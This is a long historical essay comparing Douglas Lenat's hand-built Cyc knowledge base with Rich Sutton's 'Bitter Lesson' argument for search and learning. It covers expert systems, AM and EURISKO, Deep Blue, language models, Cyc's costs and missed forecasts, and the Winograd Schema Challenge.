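# Cyc and the Bitter Lesson: hand-written knowledge as the counterexample to learning from scale

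## How Cyc was meant to work, and why Lenat thought knowledge had to come first

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write human common sense into a computer by hand, as logical statements. Cyc is central to an old dispute in artificial intelligence over whether a machine's competence should come from knowledge that people put into it or from general methods of search and learning that improve as computers get faster. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in machines, argued for general methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay does not mention Cyc, but people who discuss it often cite Cyc as the standard example of the approach that lost.

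Lenat made his name with two programs that worked by search and learning, and he started Cyc in response to the way they stopped making progress.

### Expert systems, and a car with measles

The commercial form of AI in the early 1980s was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist in a narrow field. Its builders interview the specialist, turn the answers into if-then rules, and store them in a knowledge base, a collection of facts and rules that a program can reason with. A second component, usually simple, applies the rules to each case.

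Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had helped to build Dendral, one of the first expert systems, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, used it to show how knowledge narrows a search. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone leave 42,867,912 ways of joining up the atoms. The rules of valence cut that to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum to 1,284,792, and first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648. Adding the rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data leaves one candidate. They remarked that somebody who wanted the same gain from hardware could perhaps wait until about 1995 for a machine with 43 million processors, but the knowledge was already available from chemists in 1965.

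They generalised this into the Knowledge Principle, that a system's high competence at a task comes mainly from the specific knowledge it can apply to that task. The word "specific" matters because they held that only a small part of what an expert knows is as useful in another field.

The same narrowness made expert systems brittle. They did well inside their field but failed absurdly one step outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that the car has measles. The weakness was real, and *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) had illustrated its source two years earlier with a rule that a medical expert might enter. The rule says that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, the program should conclude that the patient has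 X. This looks complete to a human reader, who knows what patients and questions are. To the program those words are empty labels, so it can't take into account that the patient may have misheard or lied.

Their remedy was to tie the labels to a general model of the world. The expert would enter into Cyc that asking in an interview is a kind of querying, which Cyc already classified as a kind of communicating. The entry for communicating listed the conditions for it to work: the listener understands the message, and the speaker wants to convey it. By negating those conditions, Cyc could generate exceptions that no doctor had added to the medical rule. For example, the patient might not have understood the question, might not have wanted to tell the truth, or might have remembered wrongly.

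The second thesis of the 1987 paper, the Breadth Hypothesis, holds that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from a distant field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit falls back on general electronics, then on a common-sense picture of water leaking from pipes, and finally turns the circuit off and on or hits it. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they called this a hypothesis rather than a principle because they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

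### Two programs that ran out

Lenat had already tried to have a machine discover knowledge for itself. His 1976 doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician), started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing which ideas to pursue. With no set target, it combined old concepts into new ones, scored how interesting the results were and continued from the best. This led it to the prime numbers and to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

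AM then all but stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics suited to the new fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to invent and revise heuristics as well. Its most famous success came in 1981, when it won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller. The journalist George Johnson credited the winning fleet to principles that EURISKO had found for itself, "with some help from its inventor"; Lenat put his own share at about 60 per cent.

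EURISKO ran for several thousand hours of processor time across half a dozen fields, and it too stalled. Lenat had expected the limit to be computing time, and had rather hoped it would be the need for better ways to represent ideas. He and Feigenbaum reported instead that the program lacked "consensus reality", the plain facts that each person assumes everyone else knows. They compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Learners pick up new things close to what they already know, so a learner that knows very little has little to build on. Haase (1987), writing from outside the project, recorded in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed.

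Two stalled programs are thin evidence for so broad a conclusion, and there were other possible explanations for why they stalled. Lenat himself attributed much of AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. A small random change to a Lisp function often produces another sensible mathematical function, but the same kind of change to a heuristic mostly produces nonsense. That would make the representation at least partly responsible. The learning methods may also have been poor. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered this and judged the methods "probably adequate", without much argument. They did answer the most natural objection, that infants seem to start from nothing and learn anyway. They replied that newborn brains are far from blank, because evolution has already fitted them to pick up the facts worth having.

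### The plan

If learning speeds up with knowledge, and no existing program had enough knowledge to get started, then somebody had to supply the first load. That gave a programme in three stages, which Lenat and Feigenbaum spread over three decades:

1. People write a large, broad knowledge base by hand. The work goes at a roughly constant rate however much the machine already contains.
2. Once the base is large enough, the system acquires knowledge faster by reading and by absorbing databases, and people mostly help it over difficulties.
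3. Reading gives out at the limit of what humanity has written down. Beyond it the system has to run experiments and make discoveries of its own.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compared the first stage, writing a million axioms by hand, to priming a pump. He said that machine reading and machine learning could then supply the rest, beginning in the mid-1990s.

In their 1985 paper, Lenat and colleagues estimated from a survey of encyclopedia articles that there are about 400 kinds of article. They counted two articles as the same kind if a person could produce the second by copying and editing the first, as with lions and tigers but not cheese and cheesemaking. A small team would encode one article of each kind. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of ten to fifty would then add the other 99 per cent, around 30,000 articles. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, would start as a copy of the entry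 for pewter. Most articles in a one-volume encyclopedia are a single paragraph, and the team expected each person to encode one paragraph a day, for a total of about 150 person-years.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected readers to feel insulted by how small the target looks. They had three rough estimates of what a person knows, all near a million concepts. One, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, is based on four lasting memories an hour from birth to age 21, which gives 800,000 over about 200,000 hours.

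In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team predicted that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. They said that if the rate did not fall, common sense was not the finite foundation they had assumed, and they would have to find other ways of organising it.

The encyclopedia turned out to be the less important half of the job. The first article the team encoded was on coke, the fuel, and they quickly captured what its three sentences stated, that coke is grey, hard, porous, mostly carbon, and useful in blast furnaces. Most of the effort went into what the writer had left out, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuels are grouped by what they do rather than how they look, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless the product were worth more than the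 ingredients. To the team's surprise, much of this unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives. Writing it down was already part of their method in 1985.

Over the following years, Cyc's main aim became writing down the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have. By 1995 Lenat was describing this work as automating "the white space in documents". Cyc's staff took pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs, facts that encyclopedias leave out. Cyc's staff would write down such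 knowledge in the most general form that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

Lenat did not think success was likely. He said in the profile *DOUG LENAT* that few people ever get even a 2 to 10 per cent chance of changing how the world works, and that those who do should take it. Yet Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude within another five years.

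### What a person writes and what the machine derives

Each statement in Cyc's knowledge base, called an assertion, is either a simple fact or a general rule. Assertions are written in CycL, a logical language that the team adopted after finding that its first, simpler format could not express statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted" something. Cyc reasons in the same way that one gets from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal", but with more steps. Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step.

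People have to write six rules beforehand:

1. People love their children.
2. It makes you happy to find out that someone you love has achieved something significant.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. For a person, a first step is a significant achievement.
5. Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

In logical notation the first of these reads

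∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y. Someone must also describe the situation in the same notation. There is a person p with a daughter d; p sees an event e; in e, d is walking; and there is no earlier event in which d walked. That last clause is what makes it a first step.

To prove that p is smiling, the machine then assumes that p is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 6 and 1 together imply that people love their daughters, a statement nobody entered, which in this case gives loves(p, d). By rule 4, the walk is a significant achievement by d, and by rule 5, p knows about it. By rule 2, p is happy, and by rule 3, p smiles. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes. These steps also serve as the explanation if a user asks why.

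The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because the rules hold only by default. Some parents do not love their children, and others are too tired to smile. Cyc handles many such exceptions by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories. For example, "you can see people's noses" holds in daylight and does not conflict with "you cannot see anything", which holds in total darkness. Because general theorem-proving in such an expressive language is too slow to be practical, Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem, such as tracing a chain of locations or balancing a chemical equation.

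Writing knowledge by hand looked feasible because one good rule could replace a huge number of separate assertions. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million assertions. Cyc's staff instead gave the system the standard biological classification and one rule, which told it to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

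### The charge of a free lunch

Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc's builders had avoided "such free-lunch tactics" as machine learning and automatic language understanding, by which he meant attempts to get the knowledge without the work of writing it by hand. His case rested largely on sentences like "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the police. Lenat held that word statistics could not determine what "they" refers to, though anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell at once. On this view, a program could not get the knowledge by reading, because it would need that knowledge in order to read.

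That premise no longer holds. Language models now routinely sort out pronouns of this kind. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and, in doing so, pick up knowledge nobody entered by hand. In 1995 Lenat could fairly answer that no one had built a program that sorted out such pronouns. But in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described the field's turn to neural networks, including language models, as a search for one sort of free lunch or another. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had already put "If only our neural net were big enough" on a list of wishes that would not come true.

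The most serious argument Lenat's side made against relying on computing power was that the work required by a blind search often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With ten options at each step, looking n steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ possibilities, and a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that faster or more parallel hardware removes a constant factor, whereas knowledge may reduce the exponent. If an expert's rules leave three options worth considering out of ten, a search ten steps deep shrinks from ten billion possibilities to about 59,000.

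The reasoning is sound for any given speed-up. It is weaker if speed-ups keep coming, because each thousandfold gain adds three more steps without anyone having to interview an expert. Lenat and Feigenbaum also allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. A large enough gain in speed could solve these without their principles.

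## Sutton's argument, and whether it covers Cyc

### Who finds the mistakes

Sutton criticised Cyc more than seventeen years before "The Bitter Lesson", on grounds that had little to do with the speed of computers. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, an essay dated 15 November 2001, he asked who finds the errors in what an AI system knows, whether the system is an expert system, a robot or "a large database like CYC". He argued that if people have to find and fix the errors, the system will always be brittle and can grow no larger than people can monitor and understand. He generalised this as the verification principle, which holds that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it in order only as far as it can check that knowledge without help.

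Sutton's main illustration is chess. Many early chess programs used hand-written rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. But there are a great many kinds of position, and every added rule could interact with the older ones in unforeseen ways, so the programs needed constant repair. They soon lost out to programs that searched, which could check a move without anyone's advice by following it forward to the positions it led to. By contrast, a program can store and reason from "Birds have wings", Sutton's example of what people type into large knowledge bases, but it can't find out whether the sentence is true.

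In a note written the day before, Sutton (2001) described what such checking would take. A program that only labels objects as chairs depends on people to tell it when it is wrong, but a robot that can try to sit down can measure how well that went and use the result to correct its own idea of what one can sit on. He admitted that this is far more work than typing. "There is a book on the table" is quick to write, but even a partial check involves the sight and feel of picking the book up. He named "Doug Lenat's CYC" as the best known of the projects he called "database AI", and described their approach as the antithesis of his own. He added that the people entering the knowledge must use the same categories and mean the same things by them, and that more cases seemed to fall outside any such scheme than inside it.

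This conflicts with Lenat and Feigenbaum's assumption that knowledge could be entered by hand at a roughly constant rate. If Sutton was right about the chess rules, each new assertion should take more work to add than the last, because it can conflict with more existing ones. Lenat did intend the machine to test its knowledge by experiment, but only in the third stage. On Sutton's principle, a project that leaves the checking until then will never build a knowledge base large enough to reach that stage.

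Cyc's design contained a partial answer. Microtheories prevent clashes between contexts, and a logical system can detect when two of its statements contradict each other. But people still have to choose the contexts, and a contradiction doesn't show which statement is false.

The principle is too strong as worded. Hardly anyone has checked in person that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, one of Sutton's own examples of database knowledge, yet people keep such facts accurate by comparing what others tell them. The argument holds up better as a claim about growth. Sutton (2001) had put it that way on 12 November, arguing that a system that relies too much on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can keep track of.

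### The argument of 2019

Computation is in the background of the 2001 texts, but *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the exponential fall in its cost. Sutton wrote that most researchers work as though the computing power available to them will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it gain the advantage. He named search and learning as two kinds of general method that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

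Sutton accepted that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thought they do in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

He supported this with four cases:

- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to capture human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search.
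- **Go.** The same thing happened twenty years later, after enormous efforts to avoid search. This time learning mattered too, because programs played against themselves to learn how good each position was.
- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
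- **Computer vision.** Early programs looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or other features that researchers had designed. Neural networks that learn their own features perform much better.

Sutton drew a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search or learning.

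Sutton does not mention Cyc in the essay. Readers applied his argument to it, and they had some reason to, because his conclusion reaches well beyond games and speech. He wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about such things as space, objects or multiple agents. They should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover these things for itself. Cyc's staff wrote simple general statements about objects and agents. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton also said that the essay owed a great deal to the period of symbolic AI he had lived through. Cyc belongs to symbolic AI, the tradition of programs that reason with explicit statements.

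### What should be true of Cyc if the pattern fits

If Cyc followed Sutton's pattern, its history should show three things. First, the hand-built knowledge should have made Cyc better at some task early on than programs without that knowledge. Second, the benefit of adding more entries should then have levelled off while the work continued. Third, a system based on search or learning should later have beaten Cyc at a task both attempted, by using more computation. A project that was never much use, or that stopped for lack of money, would also have failed, but not in the way Sutton describes.

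The third condition is the hardest to apply. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that all of Sutton's fields have goals that are easy to measure. A chess program wins or loses, a transcript matches the spoken words or doesn't, and people can label what is in a picture. Rivals in those fields could therefore compare results on the same task. Cyc was supposed to supply the common sense behind every task, and the field had no agreed score for that. Lenat and Feigenbaum's targets, such as a million concepts, measure how much the system contains, not how well it performs.

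The first condition also fits Cyc awkwardly. Sutton was describing researchers who want an improvement within the life of a project and so rely on what they already know. Lenat expected the main benefit only later, once people had entered enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to learn more on its own. So a lack of early successes would not by itself have shown that his plan was failing, although it would have made Cyc a poor match for Sutton's pattern.

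Timing is also a problem for Sutton's argument. Sutton says general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and the physicist Michael Nielsen complained in notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred. Without a date, the claim would have given little guidance to anyone deciding in 1984 how to spend the next decade.

However, one proposed limit on the lesson makes Cyc look like a better fit for it. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind, who credited rapid progress in areas such as protein folding to combining learning with scientific knowledge, such as symmetries. Rezende thought the lesson applied more where knowledge of the field is "weak or hard to express mathematically". Common sense is clearly knowledge of this kind. A symmetry in physics is exact and can be written in one line, whereas a rule such as "people love their children"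 needs exceptions.

### The chess knowledge inside Deep Blue

Chess, Sutton's first example, supports his argument less clearly than he suggested in 2019. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, could examine about 200 million positions a second. It judged them using roughly 8,000 features, and Nielsen stresses that many of these came from deep knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is worth more on a file (column) where no pawn blocks it. Deep Blue's designers gave a rook about half of that bonus if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn. This refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The team had derived many features from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

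Three of Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), listed a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the victory, along with the special chips and the parallel search. Sutton had already written in *Verification, The Key to AI* that Deep Blue relied on a human-tuned scoring function that it could not assess for itself. In 2019 he left that out and described the winning approach as simpler and based on search. Nielsen's description of Deep Blue as a hybrid is more accurate.

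Later chess programs support Sutton more strongly. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and no hand-built features, and taught itself by playing. Nielsen accepts this as evidence for the long-run claim, though he guesses that the same method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* offers Stockfish, the strongest chess program from 2020, as a counterexample, because its developers succeeded with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than that of its main rival, Leela. This is evidence against the idea that the biggest network always wins. But the small network replaced a hand-written method of judging positions, so Stockfish supports Sutton's argument about hand-built knowledge.

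Deep Blue therefore shows that hand-built knowledge can contribute to a famous victory and that a learned approach can later replace it. The knowledge worked under conditions that helped make up for its flaws: deep search compensated for gaps in the rules, and every lost game gave the engineers evidence about which rule was wrong or missing. Cyc's staff had no agreed test of failure that gave them similar evidence.

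### Are language models the winners?

People who say that Cyc lost usually mean that it lost to language models. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences (2025)* calls these models a striking example of the bitter lesson because they use none of the grammatical parsers, logical forms or knowledge-representation techniques of earlier AI. This describes the method fairly, but the models learn from an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people.

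Sutton does not treat large language models as a clear victory for the bitter lesson. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people had used his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton replied that they do exploit massive computation, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach. He was much less guarded about the old contest between general methods and symbolic ones, saying that learning and search had "just won the day". He also called the lesson an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

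Sutton's objection to language models is close to his objection to Cyc in 2001. He told Patel that a language model in conversation has no ground truth, meaning that nothing in the exchange establishes whether it said the right thing, so it cannot correct itself. Patel answered that predicting the next word and adjusting to the error is a form of correction. Sutton replied that the model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that a language model relies on people to keep its knowledge correct, who correct it in the last phase of training and then freeze it.

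By 2026 he was describing language models as evidence for both sides. He said in that interview that they are a positive example because they made enormous scaling possible, and a negative one because the internet is finite and dependence on it eventually holds them back. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports a similar view from Sutton, who added that we have to wait and see whether another approach supersedes language models.

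Patel had also asked why a machine shouldn't start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton said this had always been possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. Lenat's knowledge pump was a similar plan that started from typed assertions instead of text, so Sutton's objection would apply to Cyc too.

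Patel replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He borrowed a comparison of training text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which industry needed to reach the next stage. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games. AlphaZero, which used no human games and much more computation, was better, but both played Go better than any human. He added that language models had also moved on from text to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a reward for success. Models trained on both had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knew how to achieve that with reinforcement learning alone.

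Patel has the better evidence here, since starting from human knowledge clearly did not prevent these models from learning by practice. But Cyc's assertions may not have been as good a starting point. Training a neural network makes many small adjustments to its numbers, and later practice can keep adjusting them. But Lenat had found with EURISKO that small changes to a written heuristic mostly produce nonsense.

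In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that Sutton's lesson is about researchers building in their own understanding of a field and does not cover knowledge that other people put into the training data. Rogers argues that the comparison with chess and Go is misleading here, because a program can generate as many games as it needs, while people have to write texts. Synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that produces it learned from them. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, and that this dependence is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture.

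That conclusion is strong for facts about people and their customs but weaker for mathematics and programming. In those fields, a model can try many answers and a computer can check them, so useful training material no longer has to be written by a person.

Rogers also compares choosing training data to suit particular tests with the older practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common cases well, but developers do not know which rare ones they have missed, whereas Cyc's engineers could look up whether a particular rule was in the system.

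The resemblance is limited because the human work is different. To add a piece of common sense to Cyc, somebody had to notice it, word it as a general rule, choose its context and keep it consistent with the rest. The people whose writing trains a language model were mostly writing for other purposes, such as reporting the news or arguing with strangers. Training extracts the regularities in their writing, including many that no author stated, and corrects the model against the next word without a person marking each error. This allowed language models to grow far beyond what any staff could monitor, although it is not the check against the world that Sutton wanted. In 2001 he had said that really large knowledge systems would be impossible as long as people had to step in and correct them, but language models have become very large even though people still correct them.

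Language models have worked better than Cyc as a way of getting human knowledge into a machine. They learned common sense from text without first being given the hand-entered knowledge that Lenat had thought necessary. Their success is much weaker evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge, since they took in more of it than Cyc's staff could have typed.

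## What Cyc's record shows, and how it became the standard example

### What 2,000 person-years bought

Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in 1995, published little about the system and removed most of its public documentation around 2015. The fullest account of Cyc's growth is *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) by Yuxi Liu, a critic, which gathers the figures that Lenat and the company had given out. The knowledge base doubled about every six years and by 2022 held roughly 30 million assertions. Reaching that size took 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

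That comes to about $7 an assertion, or about eight minutes of labour if a person works 2,000 hours a year. Lenat estimated that one rule took ten times as long, about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge out of people and testing the rule. The most likely reason for the gap is that many assertions are simple facts, which staff can enter in bulk. At 80 minutes each, 2,000 person-years would produce only 3 million rules, a tenth of the knowledge base, even if nobody at Cycorp had done anything else.

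Liu estimated that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. These estimates are rough, and they fit an overall average of $7 only if assertions cost far more before 1990 or between 2010 and 2015. But press reports from 2001 and 2002 also suggest that the work got cheaper. By then the project had spent about $60 million on some 1.5 million assertions, or $40 each, and assertions added since have averaged about $5.

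The falling price could mean that Cyc had started to help acquire its own knowledge. Liu allowed for that but offered a more mundane explanation: later entries were mostly business rules that clients had already written down, which are easier to formalise than common knowledge about fruit and vegetables. Costs also fall with practice in most industries, and a sevenfold saving over three decades is small for a machine that was meant to take over most of the work.

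Cyc's growth therefore stayed tied to the size of its staff, which never went much above 200 people. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation that went into leading neural networks doubled about every six months. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, which was only a year older. At Cyc's rate, a 117-fold increase would take about 41 years. Only the growth rates can be compared, because a network's size is a count of its adjustable numbers, which are nothing like Cyc's assertions.

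### The dates that passed

Lenat repeatedly gave dates for the point at which Cyc would know enough to learn by reading.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more readily by reading | About a million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions during 2002 and 100 million by 2007, as the public joined in over the internet | About 15 million in 2015 |
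| 2001 | By 2011, Cyc would have learned everything that humanity collectively knows | Staff were still checking each axiom by hand in 2023 |

By 1995, Lenat and his staff had put a person-century of work into writing a million axioms. They had planned for roughly that much labour, but they were wrong about what it would achieve.

Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. In 1991 he expected to need ten million facts, but in 1995 he was still describing a million axioms as enough to prime the pump. In 2001 he put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions. In 2015 he said the pump was 95 per cent primed, with 15 million. In a 1989 book, he and Guha had counted a million assertions as 0.1 per cent of common sense, and by that measure Cyc had reached about 3 per cent in 2022. Because these estimates vary so much, counting assertions can't show whether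 the plan is close to working.

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason for a new push to sell the system. He said most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. By 2021 Cyc had 25 million assertions, far more than the 2015 estimate of what it would need, and it still wasn't learning by reading.

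The obstacle was turning English into CycL. In 1994, Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc's grammar component could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, Cycorp's researchers described a system that looked for new facts in text and used Cyc to check them. Human reviewers judged about half of its output correct. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus wrote that games and language software had sped up the work, but that each axiom was still "hand-checked" before it was added to Cyc.

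They also hoped that language models might translate English into CycL, and they thought ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc did. Liu saw a near-contradiction in this, because the translation requires settling what pronouns and ambiguous words refer to, which Lenat had always said takes common sense. If a language model can do it, then either the model has acquired common sense without hand-entered knowledge or the task never required common sense.

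The language model would still be doing much of what Lenat said only a large hand-built knowledge base made possible, even if it only had to translate well enough for Cyc to catch its mistakes.

### What outsiders could check

In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, reported finding very little evidence of what Cyc could or couldn't do. Some organisations had evaluated it without releasing the results, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents, abilities and limits. Cycorp had published few specific examples of Cyc reasoning with common sense, and it was unclear how much of the knowledge base concerned common sense rather than specialised subjects such as medical records or terrorism.

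The best-known public trial was Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded (Friedland et al., 2004). Cycorp and two rival teams each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for advanced school students. Their programs then had to answer exam questions the teams had not seen and explain the answers. All three did about as well as the median human candidate.

This was a respectable result for hand-built knowledge, and it shows that Liu exaggerated in writing that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. But the teams had encoded the chemistry knowledge specially for the trial, and Cycorp had no clear lead over its rivals despite two decades of accumulated common-sense knowledge that they lacked.

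In notes from 2016, Davis suggested that Cyc's team choose any task at which Cyc excelled and demonstrate it. IBM had done something similar with Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Davis observed that anyone asked to name an interesting thing done with Cyc was "largely at a loss for an answer".

Cyc's public record doesn't establish the early advantage in Sutton's pattern. It doesn't show a plateau either, because nobody outside the company measured how performance changed as the knowledge base grew from one million to 30 million assertions.

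### The pronoun test

The closest thing to a shared test of Lenat's central claim was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. It grew out of an example by Terry Winograd that closely resembles Lenat's sentence about police and demonstrators. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain the design with a pair that has become standard:

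- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

Readers see at once that "it" means the trophy when the problem is being too large, but the suitcase when the problem is being too small. A program receives one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what "it" refers to. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one and wrong for the other, so on average it does no better than chance.

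Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from how often words occur together. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear near each other. As late as 2011, it seemed reasonable to think that a program would need common-sense knowledge to pass the test.

At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance result came in 2018, at 57.1 per cent. The test is no longer a barrier for language models. Kocijan and colleagues record scores of 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November, on a standard set of 273 examples. The successful systems had learned from large amounts of text and then trained further on puzzles of this kind.

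In 2019 Lenat was still telling the scientist Stephen Wolfram that Cyc and Wolfram's question-answering system might together solve the challenge. Cycorp does not appear to have published a score for Cyc.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concluded that solving these puzzles does not show that a program has common sense. Gwern had already mocked such responses in 2020, accusing critics like Marcus of preparing excuses as the scores rose. The accusation is unfair to the argument, because people made it before any machine had succeeded. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding.

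But the argument doesn't save Lenat's position on pronouns. Programs without hand-written common sense resolved them correctly, whether or not they understood trophies and suitcases. The challenge is much weaker evidence about which of the two systems is better, because only one side reported a result.

### "I Heart Cyc"

Cyc had become a symbol in arguments about AI long before this. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everything else in the world. Yudkowsky praised EURISKO and remarked that Lenat had built it before he "started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied with "I Heart Cyc", which is reprinted in the collected debate.

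Hanson thought people who admired EURISKO should take seriously Lenat's lesson from it, that knowledge has to come first. He accepted that many of Cyc's design choices were open to criticism and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source was as large and as well integrated. He also thought machines able to use Cyc would arrive well before machines able to use ordinary human writing.

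Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment: replace every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol, and see what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, because its knowledge lies in what it does with positions. Cyc would be left with sentences about unknown symbols. Yudkowsky allowed that it might still have a real grasp of the number four and could check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but it would have no knowledge of the real world. Sutton had made a similar complaint in 2001 about the typed-in sentence "Birds have wings".

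The test proves less than Yudkowsky claimed. A language model's vocabulary also consists of arbitrary symbols, and what it has learned about them is how they relate to one another. Cyc recorded relations between its symbols too, though far fewer, and only those somebody had thought to write down.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless right about Cyc's prospects. The leading AI systems learned to use ordinary writing without importing Cyc's knowledge. By 2011 Hanson was conceding that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

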